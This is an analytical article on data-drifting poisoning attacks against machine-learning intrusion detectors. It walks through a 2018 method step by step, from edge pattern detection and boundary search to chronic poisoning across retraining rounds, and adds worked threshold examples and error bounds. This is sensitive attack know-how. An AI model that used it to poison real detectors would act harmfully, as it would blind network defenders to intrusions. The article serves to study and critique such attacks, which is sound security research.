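# Data drifting attacks: poisoning a model by shifting its training data when the learner is unknown

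## Background: retrained classifiers, poisoning and what an attacker can know

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker inserts bad samples into a machine learning system's training data to make the resulting model commit errors. A data drifting attack uses these samples to pull the training set away from the true distribution, so that any model the victim trains on it fits the wrong distribution. *BEBP* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term in work on intrusion detection systems, which monitor computer networks for signs of attack. The attacker in that paper does not know which learning algorithm the defender uses, and so targets the data. Many other researchers start from a particular algorithm, either known or imitated with a substitute, and compute the samples that would damage it most, often by bilevel optimisation (one optimisation problem nested inside another). The literature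 is inconsistent in the terms it uses to compare these two approaches.

### How a classifier learns

A classifier takes a description of something and returns a label. In intrusion detection, it typically labels a network connection, described by a row of numbers called features. KDDCUP99, an old benchmark on which Li and colleagues test their method, has 41 features per record and labels each record as normal or as one of four kinds of attack. They merge the four kinds into one label, malicious.

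Training starts with a family of functions that have adjustable parameters. The training algorithm looks for parameters that make the function's outputs closely match the labels in the training set. The learner is the algorithm together with the kind of model it produces.

Suppose each record has a single feature: the share of a machine's recent connection attempts that failed. The training set holds three normal records, at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two malicious ones, at 0.8 and 0.9 (a machine that scans a network for open ports fails often). One learner might switch from normal to malicious halfway between the highest normal record and the lowest malicious one, at 0.6. Another might average each class and switch halfway between the averages, at about 0.54. This switching point is called the decision boundary, and with 41 features it is a surface. Both learners classify all five training records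 correctly, but the first would label a new record at 0.58 normal and the second would label it malicious. This is one reason an attacker would want to know which learner the defender uses.

What the defender cares about is traffic that the model has not seen, and the theory promises good performance there only on a condition. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, set it out in terms of PAC learning (short for "probably approximately correct"). Assume that every pair of features x and label y comes from one fixed but unknown distribution D. The quantity to make small is the expected loss of a function h,

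r(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D,

where ℓ measures how wrong the prediction h(x) is when the true label is y. Nobody knows D, so the learner minimises the average loss over its n training samples:

r̂(h) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

If the learner has enough samples and comes close to this minimum, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the function it finds has an expected loss within a small ε of the lowest in the family.

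All of this assumes that D is the same distribution in training, testing and deployment. If the training samples come from some other distribution D′, the guarantee holds for D′ instead. A model can then fit its training data well and still be a poor detector. Papernot and colleagues trace most attacks on machine learning to such a mismatch, which the attacker creates either in training or at the time of use. They also point out that the guarantee concerns an average, so a model can be badly wrong where D puts almost no probability, with almost no effect on its measured accuracy. In the toy example, there are no data between 0.4 and 0.8, so where the boundary falls in that range depends largely on the learner, and a few records added there could move it.

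### Why detectors need retraining

Traffic changes even when nobody is attacking the detector. This natural drift has two main forms, which correspond to the two factors of the joint distribution p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x). Under covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) does not. For example, when a company adopts video calls, long connections with heavy traffic become common but are as harmless as before. Under concept drift, p(y | x) changes, so the same features call for a different label. If the company bans a remote-access program that its staff used to run, connections that were normal before the ban become a warning sign. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) uses "concept drift" for both forms, and distinguishes "virtual" drift, in p(x) alone, from "real" drift, in p(y | x).

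The data distribution can change suddenly or slowly. In what Korycki and Krawczyk call incremental drift, the data at any moment follow a mixture (1 − α)D₀ + αD₁ of the old distribution D₀ and the new distribution D₁, where α rises steadily from 0 to 1.

Operators therefore retrain their models from time to time on newer records, and those records need labels. An expert can label some of them, but hardly all, because the work takes time and money. A cheaper option is self-labelling, in which the operator trains the next model on the labels that the current model gave to the new records. Any mistake the current model makes then enters the next model's training data as a correct label. For example, suppose a record arrives at 0.58 when the learner's boundary is at 0.6. The model labels it normal, and it joins the training set as normal, whatever it really was. Retraining then moves the boundary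 to the midpoint between 0.58 and 0.8, which is 0.69, without anyone having checked the record.

### Poisoning and evasion

An intruder can get past such a detector without touching its training. A scan that would score 0.8 can slow down until it scores 0.55, and the model with its boundary at 0.6 lets it through. This is evasion. The model stays as it was, and the next intruder has to put on the disguise again. A poisoner sends the record at 0.58 before retraining, and afterwards traffic at 0.65, which the old model would have caught, passes as it is. (Traffic at 0.8 does not. One added record has bought a strip of the feature's range, no more.)

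*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes poisoning attacks, which happen while a model is being trained, from evasion attacks, which happen once it is deployed. Older work makes much the same distinction between "causative" and "exploratory" attacks. The taxonomy dates the first poisoning attacks on security software to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters.

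Li and colleagues argue that an outsider can influence the training data through periodic retraining, because the system has to take in new data from the environment in which it works, and the attacker is part of that environment. They grant that operators guard the training data closely and that altering it directly is hard.

Poisoning of this kind can look much like natural drift, but it calls for the opposite response. In natural drift, the deployment distribution moves and the training set should follow it. In an attack, the training set moves while real traffic stays the same, so the model should not adapt. The two may be hard to tell apart from the training set alone, because a set in which a share α of the samples comes from the attacker has the same mixture form as incremental drift caught partway. Korycki and Krawczyk argue that existing drift detectors cannot distinguish them. These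 detectors track the classifier's error rate, or the statistical distance between older and newer data, and raise an alarm past some threshold without examining what the new samples contain. An attacker might exploit this by faking a drift when there is no real one, so that the system adapts to it. Or the attacker might wait for a real drift and add samples that contradict it, which slows the adaptation the defender needs.

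### What a poisoner can do, and how much of it

Researchers make quite different assumptions about what a poisoner can do. In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sort attacks by what the attacker manipulates. Some attacks change only the labels of existing samples, some slightly alter only the features, and others change both or fabricate whole samples. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who can add samples each time the system retrains but cannot relabel or edit existing training samples. They criticise an earlier method, the label contamination attack, for assuming that outsiders could change labels, which they think is difficult in practice. If the operator relies on self-labelling, an attacker who only adds samples doesn't choose their labels either, and can at best choose points whose labels are predictable.

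Poisoning attacks also differ in their aims. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, distinguishes indiscriminate poisoning, which raises the error on clean inputs generally, from targeted poisoning, which causes errors on a specific set of inputs. In a backdoor attack, the poisoner trains the model to give a chosen label to any input that contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, and later adds the trigger to inputs that they want to receive that label.

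Li and colleagues want to lower both a detector's accuracy and its detection rate, the share of malicious samples that it flags. The detection rate is TP / (TP + FN), where TP is the number of malicious samples flagged and FN is the number missed. Accuracy can be high while the detection rate is low. If 100 of 10,000 records are malicious, a model that calls everything normal is 99% accurate and has a detection rate of zero. A modest fall in accuracy may therefore hide a much larger fall in the detection of attacks, which is the purpose of an intrusion detection system, so it matters which of the two figures fell in any reported result.

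The number or share of training samples that the attacker may add is the poisoning budget. Li and colleagues write the limit as

N(D_a) < η · N(D_tr),

so that the count of added samples stays below a fraction η of the training set. One of their training sets has 6,472 records (2,000 normal, the rest malicious), and an η of 0.1 would allow 647 more, or about 9% of the enlarged set. Over repeated retraining such a limit can be looser than it sounds. If the attacker may add a tenth of the current set in each of five rounds, with no clean records arriving in between and nothing thrown out, poison makes up about 38% of the data at the end. Cinà and colleagues class up to 10% as a small amount of poisoning and up to 30% as a medium one.

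The amount of data an attacker must poison also depends on the goal. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, implanted backdoors by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data, or one record in 100,000, while performance on clean traffic stayed close to normal. A backdoor has to tie a label to a pattern that ordinary traffic lacks, so there is little clean data to outweigh. An attacker who wants errors on ordinary traffic has to compete with the honest records that describe it, so the 0.001% figure should not be taken as enough to cause a general loss of accuracy.

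### What the attacker knows

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) divides an attacker's knowledge into four components: the training data, the set of features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. Few real attackers do, but the case gives defenders an upper bound on the damage. An attacker who lacks some of the four can often compensate, usually by collecting data from a similar source, perhaps asking the target model to label them, and training a surrogate model on the result. The attacker then designs poison against the surrogate and hopes that it also works on the target. Cinà and colleagues found that most poisoning attacks in black-box settings had used this method.

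| What the attacker has | What is missing | Usual names |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, features, learner and trained parameters | Nothing | White-box; perfect knowledge |
| Training data, and the current model's label for any input | Learner and parameters | "Black-box" in Li and colleagues; grey-box by the scheme of Biggio and Roli |
| Training data only | Learner, parameters and any answer from the model | No settled name |
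| Similar data and a surrogate trained on them | The actual training data and parameters, sometimes the learner | Grey-box in Biggio and Roli; "black-box transfer" in Cinà and colleagues |
| The ability to submit samples | Nearly everything, sometimes even the model's answers | Black-box; "zero-knowledge" in Biggio and Roli if answers come back |

The term "black-box" therefore appears in at least three of the five rows. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) uses it only for an attacker who can query the model and knows nothing else about it. Vassilev and colleagues define it similarly but don't require query access. The attacker in Li and colleagues knows too much to meet either definition. They first state that this attacker knows only the training data, but their formal definition of the attacker's knowledge also includes the labels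 the model returns for inputs. Not knowing the learner is a real handicap for the attacker, but the training data are a large asset. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) even claims that access to them alone gives an attacker the advantage over any defender. Two "black-box" results are hard to compare without knowing whether each attacker had the training data and whether each could query the model.

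Even the attacker in the bottom row knows something about the classifier. Biggio and Roli object to the phrase "zero knowledge" because anyone attacking a classifier knows what task it performs, and hence roughly what data it learned from, and must also have some idea of which features it uses. Their example is a malware detector that judges programs by how they behave when run, which an attacker cannot affect by adding code that never executes.

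## The case for shifting the data when the learner is unknown

An attacker who has the training data but does not know the learner can still count on it to try to fit whatever the training set contains. Li and colleagues base data drifting on this, and define it only as injecting samples so that the target models "can not well fit for the real distribution of training data". The definition does not specify how far the distribution has to move, or how badly a model has to fit before the attack counts as a success. The term also appears in the abstract of the May 2018 conference version, titled *Chronic Poisoning against Machine Learning Based IDSs Using Edge Pattern Detection*.

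### The argument, step by step

Li and colleagues begin with earlier attacks, most of which use gradients. The attacker calculates how the victim's error would change if a poison sample moved slightly, then moves the sample in the direction that raises the error fastest. This calculation needs a formula for how the retrained model depends on the sample, and the formula differs between learners. An outsider doesn't know the learner, so they can't choose the formula. But every learner fits its model to the training data, so the outsider should distort the data so that fitting it produces a worse model.

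The weakest step in the argument is the claim by Li and colleagues that gradient attacks, which were developed against support vector machines (SVMs) and principal component analysis, do not work on other learners. They do not test this claim, because they compare their method only with two simple baselines that do not use gradients. The best-known formula, which is for attacking SVMs, does not carry over. Papernot and colleagues explain that it assumes a new poison sample leaves the set of support vectors (the few training points that fix an SVM's boundary) unchanged, and a naive Bayes classifier has no support vectors. They also describe a more general method that covers any learner with a convex loss and continuous inputs, though its user must still specify the learner. Even samples produced with a formula that applies only to SVMs may harm other learners.

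Li and colleagues never state the step about fitting, but it is better supported, because all supervised learners minimise some average loss on the training samples. Papernot and colleagues make that point but reject the conclusion. They argue that an attack on training requires some knowledge of the learner, because the attacker has to find changes to the data that do damage. The two views conflict less than they seem to, since an attacker who doesn't know the learner can be sure of changing the distribution it fits without being sure that the change will do damage.

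### Why next to the boundary

Li and colleagues add a claim about where the injected samples should go. They take a model that the defender has already trained, with a decision function f that equals zero on the decision boundary, and define the set of useful samples as

D_a = { x_a : d(x_a, x_b) < τ for some x_b with f(x_b) = 0 },

where d is the ordinary straight-line distance and τ is a small threshold. They call this the best strategy for making the drift as large as possible, and give no proof.

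The limits on their attacker may explain this, because under self-labelling the current model labels whatever the attacker injects. A sample deep inside normal traffic is labelled normal and changes the model little. A sample deep inside malicious traffic would move the boundary a long way if it were labelled normal, but the model will label it malicious. The attacker's best option is therefore a sample as far towards the malicious side as the model will still label normal, which is just short of the boundary. An attacker who could choose the labels would do better to place samples further into malicious traffic.

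This claim is in some tension with the argument that leads to it. The training data alone do not determine a model's boundary, as the toy learners with thresholds at 0.6 and 0.54 showed. Li and colleagues' sample-generating algorithm finds the boundary from the target model's answers. So their attacker does not need the learner's formula but does need its output, or at least a surrogate whose boundary lies in nearly the same place.

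### How much harm a given share of poison can do

Suppose an idealised learner picks, from a fixed class of functions, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on its training set. The set contains honest records and m injected ones, and the best function in the class makes k mistakes on the honest records. That function makes at most m mistakes on the injected records, so it makes at most k + m in total. The function the learner picks makes no more than that in total, so it makes at most k + m mistakes on the honest records. Each injected record therefore adds at most one mistake to the k that the best function makes on the honest records.

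The same argument works for distributions. Let P be the true distribution, Q the distribution of the injected samples and e the injected share. The training data then follow the mixture

P′ = (1 − e)P + eQ.

One way to measure the distortion is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. For an event A,

|P(A) − P′(A)| = e · |P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ e,

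so the distance between P and P′ is at most e, whatever the attacker injects. No classifier's error rate can differ by more than e between the two distributions.

Now write r_P(h) for the error rate of a function h on P. Let h* be the function in the class with the lowest error on P, and h′ the one with the lowest error on P′. Then

(1 − e) r_P(h′) ≤ r_P′(h′) ≤ r_P′(h*) ≤ (1 − e) r_P(h*) + e.

The left-hand inequality drops the errors of h′ on Q, which cannot be negative. The middle one holds because h′ minimises the error on P′, and the last because h* cannot be wrong on more than all of Q. Dividing by 1 − e gives

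r_P(h′) ≤ r_P(h*) + e/(1 − e).

The ratio e/(1 − e) is the number of injected samples divided by the number of honest ones. Li and colleagues cap this ratio with their budget η. With η at 0.1, an exact error minimiser loses at most ten percentage points of accuracy. After five such rounds with no clean records added in between, it loses at most 61 points. Once the injected samples outnumber the honest ones, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the loss.

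The mixture describes an attacker who adds records without changing the honest ones. An attacker who can relabel chosen records has about twice the effect with the same budget, because each change removes a correct vote and adds a wrong one. If a region contains 100 honest records, an attacker must add 101 records to outvote them, but need only change 51 labels. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a full example in which a budget slightly above half of the permitted error rate is enough to make an error minimiser fail. Li and colleagues therefore weaken their attacker considerably by assuming that outsiders cannot change existing labels.

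### A limit that no learner escapes

The bound above protects a defender who has an ideal learner, and a much older result shows that no other learner could guarantee more in general. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li study a model that Valiant proposed in 1985. Each training example the learner requests is honest with probability 1 − e and chosen by the adversary with probability e. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) describes this malicious noise model as the same mixture of an honest and an arbitrary distribution. Kearns and Li prove that, for any class of functions that is not trivially small, no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε if the noise rate is ε/(1 + ε) or more. At noise rate e, therefore, no learner can guarantee an error rate below e/(1 − e), which matches the upper bound.

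Diochnos gives a version of the proof that is short enough to follow with numbers. Suppose the noise rate e is 0.1, and traffic is of a common kind with probability 8/9 and a rare kind with probability 1/9. The learner knows that the common kind is normal, but has to find out whether the rare kind is normal or malicious. Whenever the adversary gets a turn, it sends a record of the rare kind with the wrong label. The learner then sees the rare kind with its true label at a rate of 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1, and with its false label at a rate of 0.1. If the true label were the opposite one, the adversary could use the same strategy and the training data would look identical. The learner can therefore only guess, and a wrong guess gives an error of 1/9, which is e/(1 − e).

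More data will not help the learner. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, the limit holds for any sample size, and the number of examples a learner needs grows steeply as the noise rate approaches it. More computing power will not help either, because Kearns and Li already allow the learner an unlimited amount of it.

This result supports the data-first view better than anything in the 2018 paper. The malicious noise model lets the adversary use unlimited computation and see the learner's internal state, but the adversary in the proof does neither. It needs to know the true labels and the distribution of the traffic, and it uses the same strategy against every learner. So an attacker can sometimes do the maximum harm without knowing anything about the learner.

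Such impossibility proofs depend on rather special situations, though. *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (2017) points out that they rely heavily on wrong labels and on a carefully chosen distribution. Real traffic may not contain a rare kind of record that appears at exactly the right frequency and whose label the learner cannot infer from anything else. The attacker in Li and colleagues can attach a wrong label to a record only if the current model already misclassifies it.

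### Distortions that do no harm

The derivation of the bound also shows what the attacker must achieve to reach it. Keeping the terms that it dropped gives

r_P(h′) − r_P(h*) ≤ e/(1 − e) · [r_Q(h*) − r_Q(h′)].

The bracket equals one only if the best classifier gets every injected sample wrong and the poisoned classifier gets every one right. Injected samples that the best classifier gets right add nothing to it.

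A large distortion can therefore be harmless to this learner. Suppose someone flips each label in the training set at random with probability 0.2. This puts the data at a large total variation distance, 0.2, from the true distribution. But a function with true error r has an error of 0.2 + 0.6r on the flipped data, so a perfect classifier scores 0.2 and one with a true error of 0.1 scores 0.26. The flips don't change how the functions rank, and Diochnos shows that with enough data an error minimiser still finds a good one at any flip rate below one half. So an attacker's distortion has to pull consistently in one direction, which fits Li and colleagues' instinct that placement matters.

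Their own boundary samples run into a harder problem. Suppose that the injected samples all carry the labels that the current model h₀ gave them, that the honest records carry their true labels, and that h₀ belongs to the class that the learner searches. Then h₀ makes no mistakes on Q, and

(1 − e) r_P(h′) ≤ r_P′(h′) ≤ r_P′(h₀) = (1 − e) r_P(h₀).

Poison of this kind could stop an exact error minimiser from improving on the current model, by adding that model's mistakes to the training data, but could not make the retrained model less accurate than the current one.

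Li and colleagues nonetheless report that detectors get much worse, so something this calculation leaves out must cause the damage. One possible cause is the finite training set. Where honest records are sparse, counting mistakes leaves the boundary's position open, and a few injected records can determine it. The other possible cause is the learner, since Li and colleagues attack naive Bayes, logistic regression and several kinds of SVM, none of which minimises the error rate.

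### Learners that minimise something else

Practical learners don't minimise the number of mistakes directly, because finding the function with the fewest is often computationally intractable. Diochnos proves this even for a very simple class, rules that require every feature on some list to be present. The usual remedy is a convex surrogate, a smoother loss that an algorithm can minimise efficiently. SVMs use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where the label y is +1 or −1. A misclassified sample's loss grows with its distance from the boundary, so one distant sample can outweigh many clean ones near the boundary, and the rule of one extra mistake per injected record no longer holds.

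The damage depends on the margin γ, the width of the empty strip between the classes relative to the spread of the data. *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* (2020) reviews results in which a learner with a convex surrogate loss can guarantee an error of ε only if the corrupted share of the data stays below a constant times ε·γ. A corrupted share of e may therefore cause an error on the order of e/γ, or about ten times e if the margin is a tenth. Without any margin, a small corrupted share can make such a learner fail badly.

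Milder corruption can also make a learner fail. *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise* (2015) proves that hinge loss minimisation can miss the best linear classifier, however much data it gets, when the inputs are uniform over a disc and each label flips with an arbitrarily small probability that varies by location. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2019) extends the failure to convex surrogates in general and to data with a margin, where the learner may do no better than chance. Both proofs use noise designed to cause the failure, and that noise flips labels, whereas Li and colleagues add records. The proofs therefore show that the e/(1 − e) bound is unsafe for such learners, but they don't predict what a particular attack would do.

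A defender can weight each sample to limit how much corrupted ones affect the loss. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2024) does this for the hinge loss. If the data have a margin and satisfy certain conditions on their distribution, the reweighted learner tolerates a rate of malicious noise that does not shrink as the defender asks for higher accuracy. The same poisoned data can therefore affect two defenders very differently.

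Another check works for any loss. The training set includes the honest records, so a model that makes many mistakes on them must have a high training error. Kearns and Li prove that if the noise rate is below ε/4 and the model disagrees with at most ε/2 of a large enough training sample, its true error is very probably below ε. For example, with just under 2% poison, a model that fits all but 4% of its training data should be wrong on less than 8% of real traffic. The theorem assumes that the honest records are correctly labelled, which self-labelling does not ensure.

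### One feature, two possible learners

In a small example that combines these pieces, each record has one feature. There are 100 normal records, all between 0 and 3.5 with a mean of 2, and 100 malicious records, all at least 6.5 with a mean of 8. The defender uses one of the two kinds of learner from the earlier toy example, but the attacker does not know which.

- The nearest-mean classifier, which goes by the class averages, has its threshold at (2 + 8)/2 = 5.
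- The maximum-margin classifier, which goes by the closest records of the two classes and is an SVM in one dimension, has its threshold at (3.5 + 6.5)/2 = 5.

The two models agree on every input, so even unlimited queries would not tell the attacker which one is running.

The attacker sends 20 records at 4.8. Either model calls them normal, and they enter the training set with that label. The mean of the normal class rises to (100 × 2 + 20 × 4.8)/120, or about 2.47, and the nearest-mean threshold moves to about 5.23. The highest normal record is now at 4.8, so the maximum-margin threshold moves to (4.8 + 6.5)/2 = 5.65. Malicious traffic at 5.2 now gets past either model, and traffic at 5.5 gets past the maximum-margin classifier alone. In this example the direction of the shift does not depend on the learner, but its size does: 0.65 for one and 0.23 for the other. (With a single feature,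 a threshold can only go up or down. With 41 features, a flexible model could bend around the injected records and keep the rest of its boundary where it was.)

The attacker could have put the 20 records elsewhere:

| Position of the 20 records | Label from the current model | New nearest-mean threshold | New maximum-margin threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | Normal | −3.50 | 5.00 |
| 2 | Normal | 5.00 | 5.00 |
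| 3.5 | Normal | 5.13 | 5.00 |
| 4.8 | Normal | 5.23 | 5.65 |
| 4.9 | Normal | 5.24 | 5.70 |
| 6 | Malicious | 4.83 | 4.75 |

Li and colleagues' claim about placement holds between 2 and the boundary. Both thresholds move further towards the malicious side as the records get closer to 5, and records among the normal traffic have no effect on the maximum-margin classifier. Past the boundary the attack backfires, because the records are labelled malicious and both thresholds fall.

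The records at −100 don't affect the maximum-margin classifier, but they make the nearest-mean classifier flag all 100 honest normal records. Its error rate on honest data is then 50%, whereas the bound for the same injected share limits an exact error minimiser to 10%. An attacker who wanted general disruption and knew that the defender used class means would choose −100 over 4.8. But this would cause false alarms and no missed attacks, and the defender would notice at once.

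The records at 4.8 cause no mistakes on the honest data. Both new thresholds are still below 6.5, where the malicious records begin, so accuracy on traffic like the training set would still be perfect. As in the earlier example, one round moves the threshold across only a narrow range of values, and here no real traffic fell in that range. To lower the measured detection rate without changing the malicious traffic, the attacker has to push the threshold above 6.5, which takes more rounds.

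The budget also matters, but its effect depends on the learner. A single record at 4.8 moves the maximum-margin threshold to 5.65, and further copies add nothing. The same record moves the nearest-mean threshold only to 5.01, but each additional copy moves it further. It matches the maximum-margin threshold at 87 records and reaches 5.70 at 100. An attacker who cannot see the learner therefore knows which way the threshold will move, but not whether one record will be enough.

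## How the 2018 method generates its samples

Li and colleagues build their attack from four procedures. Edge pattern detection finds normal records on the outer edge of the normal data, and is the only procedure that works without the model's outputs. Boundary pattern detection uses these records to create new samples next to the decision boundary. A batch version repeats both steps on random subsets to get more samples. Chronic poisoning adds the samples to the training set, retrains the model and begins again.

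### Edge pattern detection

An edge pattern is a record on the outer surface of its class. *Selecting critical patterns based on local geometrical and statistical information* (Li and Maguire, 2011) describes a way to find such records in order to cut a training set down to those that carry the essential information. Earlier selection methods depended on a particular classifier, while this one relies mainly on where the records lie. Li and Maguire tested it with neural networks, SVMs and nearest-neighbour classifiers, and found that the reduced sets preserved the decision surface, so edge patterns are an attractive starting point for an attacker who does not know the learner.

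The 2018 paper uses the algorithm without spelling it out. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Hyperparameter Selection of One-class Support Vector Machine by Self-adaptive Data Shifting*, list the steps (Wang and Liu also worked on the 2018 attack). For each record x in a set of N normal records:

1. Find the k nearest neighbours of x, where k is 5 log₁₀ N, rounded up.
2. For each neighbour xⱼ, take the arrow of length one that points from it towards x, vⱼ = (x − xⱼ)/‖x − xⱼ‖.
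3. Add up the arrows to get n = Σ vⱼ.
4. Count the arrows that lie within 90 degrees of n, which are those with vⱼ · n ≥ 0. If they make up at least 90% of the k arrows, x is an edge pattern and n is its outward direction.

Suppose there are nine normal records with two features, one at each combination of the values 1, 2 and 3, so k is 5. The five nearest neighbours of the record at (3, 2) are at (3, 1), (3, 3), (2, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 3), all level with it or to its left. The arrows add up to (2.41, 0), so the outward direction is straight to the right, and all five pass the test. The record at (2, 2) has neighbours on every side, so its arrows largely cancel out. Only three of the five pass, and it is the only one of the nine records that is not an edge pattern.

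Wang and colleagues justify the direction with a short calculation. Let p be the density of the normal data. In a small ball of radius r around x, the average offset from x to the data is approximately

r²/(D + 2) · ∇p(x)/p(x),

where D is the number of features and ∇p is the gradient of p, which points to where the data get denser fastest. The reversed arrows therefore point to where the data thin out fastest. Wang and colleagues give every arrow the same length because a single distant neighbour could otherwise dominate the sum. Nothing in the calculation refers to malicious traffic, so the outward direction may or may not lead there.

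Steinbuss and Böhm (2020), in *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones*, describe another test, which fits an SVM for each record to check whether a flat surface can separate that record from all its neighbours. Wang and colleagues consider this test far too slow. *Efficient SVDD Sampling with Approximation Guarantees for the Decision Boundary* (2020) criticises edge detectors more generally for sometimes returning a poor sample of the data and for having settings whose effect is hard to understand.

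The test is also more likely to pass interior records when there are many features. A record in the middle of 17 neighbours (the value of k for 2,000 records) that lie in random directions almost never passes with two features, but passes about three times in four with 41. The product vⱼ · n is 1, from the arrow's product with itself, plus its products with the other 16 arrows. With two features, those 16 products often add up to less than −1, which makes vⱼ · n negative. With 41 features, random arrows are nearly at right angles, so the 16 products add up to little and each arrow fails only about 5% of the time. Real traffic features are correlated and probably fill far fewer than 41 directions, so the true pass rate should be lower, but a detector of this kind may well pick up many interior records.

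### Boundary pattern detection

Wang and colleagues moved each edge pattern outwards by a fixed distance, the average gap between edge patterns and their neighbours. This gave them artificial outliers for tuning a one-class SVM, a model that learns a boundary around normal data without any malicious examples. They used the outliers only to check candidate models and warned that training on them, even as outliers, would shift the boundary towards them. The 2018 attack is meant to cause a similar shift, but its samples enter the training set as normal data.

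Li and colleagues replace the fixed distance with a search that depends on the current model's predictions. The search starts at an edge pattern with a step size λ. If the model classifies the current point as normal, the search moves outwards by λ. If the model classifies it as malicious, the search moves back by λ and then cuts λ to a third of its value. The search runs for a set number of iterations and keeps the normal points that lie close to the boundary.

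The one-feature example has its threshold at 5 and its highest normal record at 3.5. With an initial step of 1, the search goes as follows:

| Check | Point | Model's label | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | Normal | Out by 1 |
| 2 | 4.50 | Normal | Out by 1 |
| 3 | 5.50 | Malicious | Back by 1, then cut the step to 0.33 |
| 4 | 4.50 | Normal | Out by 0.33 |
| 5 | 4.83 | Normal | Out by 0.33 |
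| 6 | 5.17 | Malicious | Back by 0.33, then cut the step to 0.11 |
| 7 | 4.83 | Normal | Out by 0.11 |
| 8 | 4.94 | Normal | Out by 0.11 |
| 9 | 5.06 | Malicious | Back by 0.11, then cut the step to 0.04 |

Three more checks bring it to 4.98. The full step back always returns the search to a point that the model has already called normal. The boundary then lies at most three of the new, shorter steps ahead, so the search is sure to cross it again. In this run the remaining gap shrinks to a third with every three checks. (One of those three is a waste, because it asks for a label that the search already has. Repeatedly halving the interval between the last normal and the first malicious point would shrink it to an eighth in three checks.)

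The pseudocode produces this trace, but the accompanying equations do not. Their indices are off by one, so each move responds to the label of the previous point instead of the current one. If the equations are followed literally, the search reaches 6.5 before its first step back. The steps back are then 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on, which total only 0.5, so the search settles at 6.0, on the malicious side, and never returns to the boundary.

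The rule for keeping points has a more serious gap. A point qualifies if some boundary point, where the model's output is zero, lies within the threshold τ of it. But Li and colleagues specify that the model outputs only the labels normal and abnormal. Neither label is zero, and a single label doesn't show how far a point is from the boundary. An attacker would have to infer closeness from a change of label. If the model labels 4.83 normal and 5.17 abnormal, the boundary lies somewhere between them, so 4.83 is at most 0.34 away from it. This also works with many features, because the nearest boundary point can't be further away than the point where the line between the two samples crosses the boundary.

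Li and colleagues set τ equal to λ, apparently the initial step size. In the trace λ is 1, so 4.50 counts as close to the boundary, along with 4.83, 4.94 and 4.98. One edge pattern gives these four boundary samples in twelve checks. The loose threshold does little harm in this example, because twenty samples spread evenly over those four values would move the nearest-mean classifier's boundary from 5 to about 5.23, compared with 5.25 for twenty samples right at the boundary. The paper does not report the step size or number of iterations used in its experiments.

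### The batch version

Many searches never meet the boundary. Suppose that in the nine-record grid the model classifies a record as malicious when its first feature exceeds 5. The search from (3, 2) goes right and crosses the boundary at (5, 2). The searches from the two right-hand corners go diagonally and cross at (5, 5) and (5, −1). The searches from the middle of the top and bottom edges run parallel to the boundary, and the three from the left edge lead away from it, so only three of the eight edge patterns produce samples.

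Li and colleagues give a different reason for the batch version, that the full set contains few edge patterns. They draw enough random subsets of L records to cover the normal data once if none overlapped, and run edge pattern detection on each subset. A record in the interior of the full set can lie on the surface of a subset, but Li and colleagues accept this because boundary pattern detection can move the point out to the boundary wherever it starts.

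With 100 normal records on a line, k is 10 and the test allows one neighbour on the wrong side, so typically only the two highest records qualify as edge patterns facing the boundary. Taking the highest record from each of ten random subsets of ten records gives up to ten starting points. On a line, these all lead to the same threshold, so the extra starting points mostly produce near-copies. With more features, they lead to different parts of the boundary, and a flexible model that could bend around a few isolated samples has to deal with many.

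Li and colleagues use synthetic data to show the gain in samples. It is less clear whether real traffic has the same shortage of edge patterns, because interior records can easily pass the test when there are many features. The batch version may also produce more samples than the attacker is allowed to inject, since the pseudocode collects them all without selecting among them or applying the budget η.

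### Chronic poisoning

In each round of the outer loop, the attacker runs the batch version on the current training set and model, adds the resulting samples to the training set as normal records, and waits for the defender to retrain. The next round uses the new model and the enlarged training set. Because that set includes the earlier poison, boundary samples from one round can serve as edge patterns in the next, and the search starts closer to the boundary. Li and colleagues liken the procedure to an earlier slow attack named after the boiling frog.

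Repetition matters because each shift of the boundary allows samples in new positions. A record at 5.2 backfires while the threshold is 5, but enters the training set as a normal record once a round has moved the threshold to 5.25.

The two learners from the one-feature example respond to this differently. The 200 honest records are the same as before, and the malicious ones among them average 8, with a minimum of 6.5. In each round the attacker injects 20 records just below the current threshold, and no other records arrive. Each column of thresholds shows a separate run against one learner.

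| Rounds | Records injected | Nearest-mean threshold | Maximum-margin threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 20 | 5.25 | 5.75 |
| 2 | 40 | 5.45 | 6.13 |
| 3 | 60 | 5.61 | 6.31 |
| 5 | 100 | 5.85 | 6.45 |
| 10 | 200 | 6.24 | just under 6.50 |
| 16 | 320 | 6.51 | just under 6.50 |

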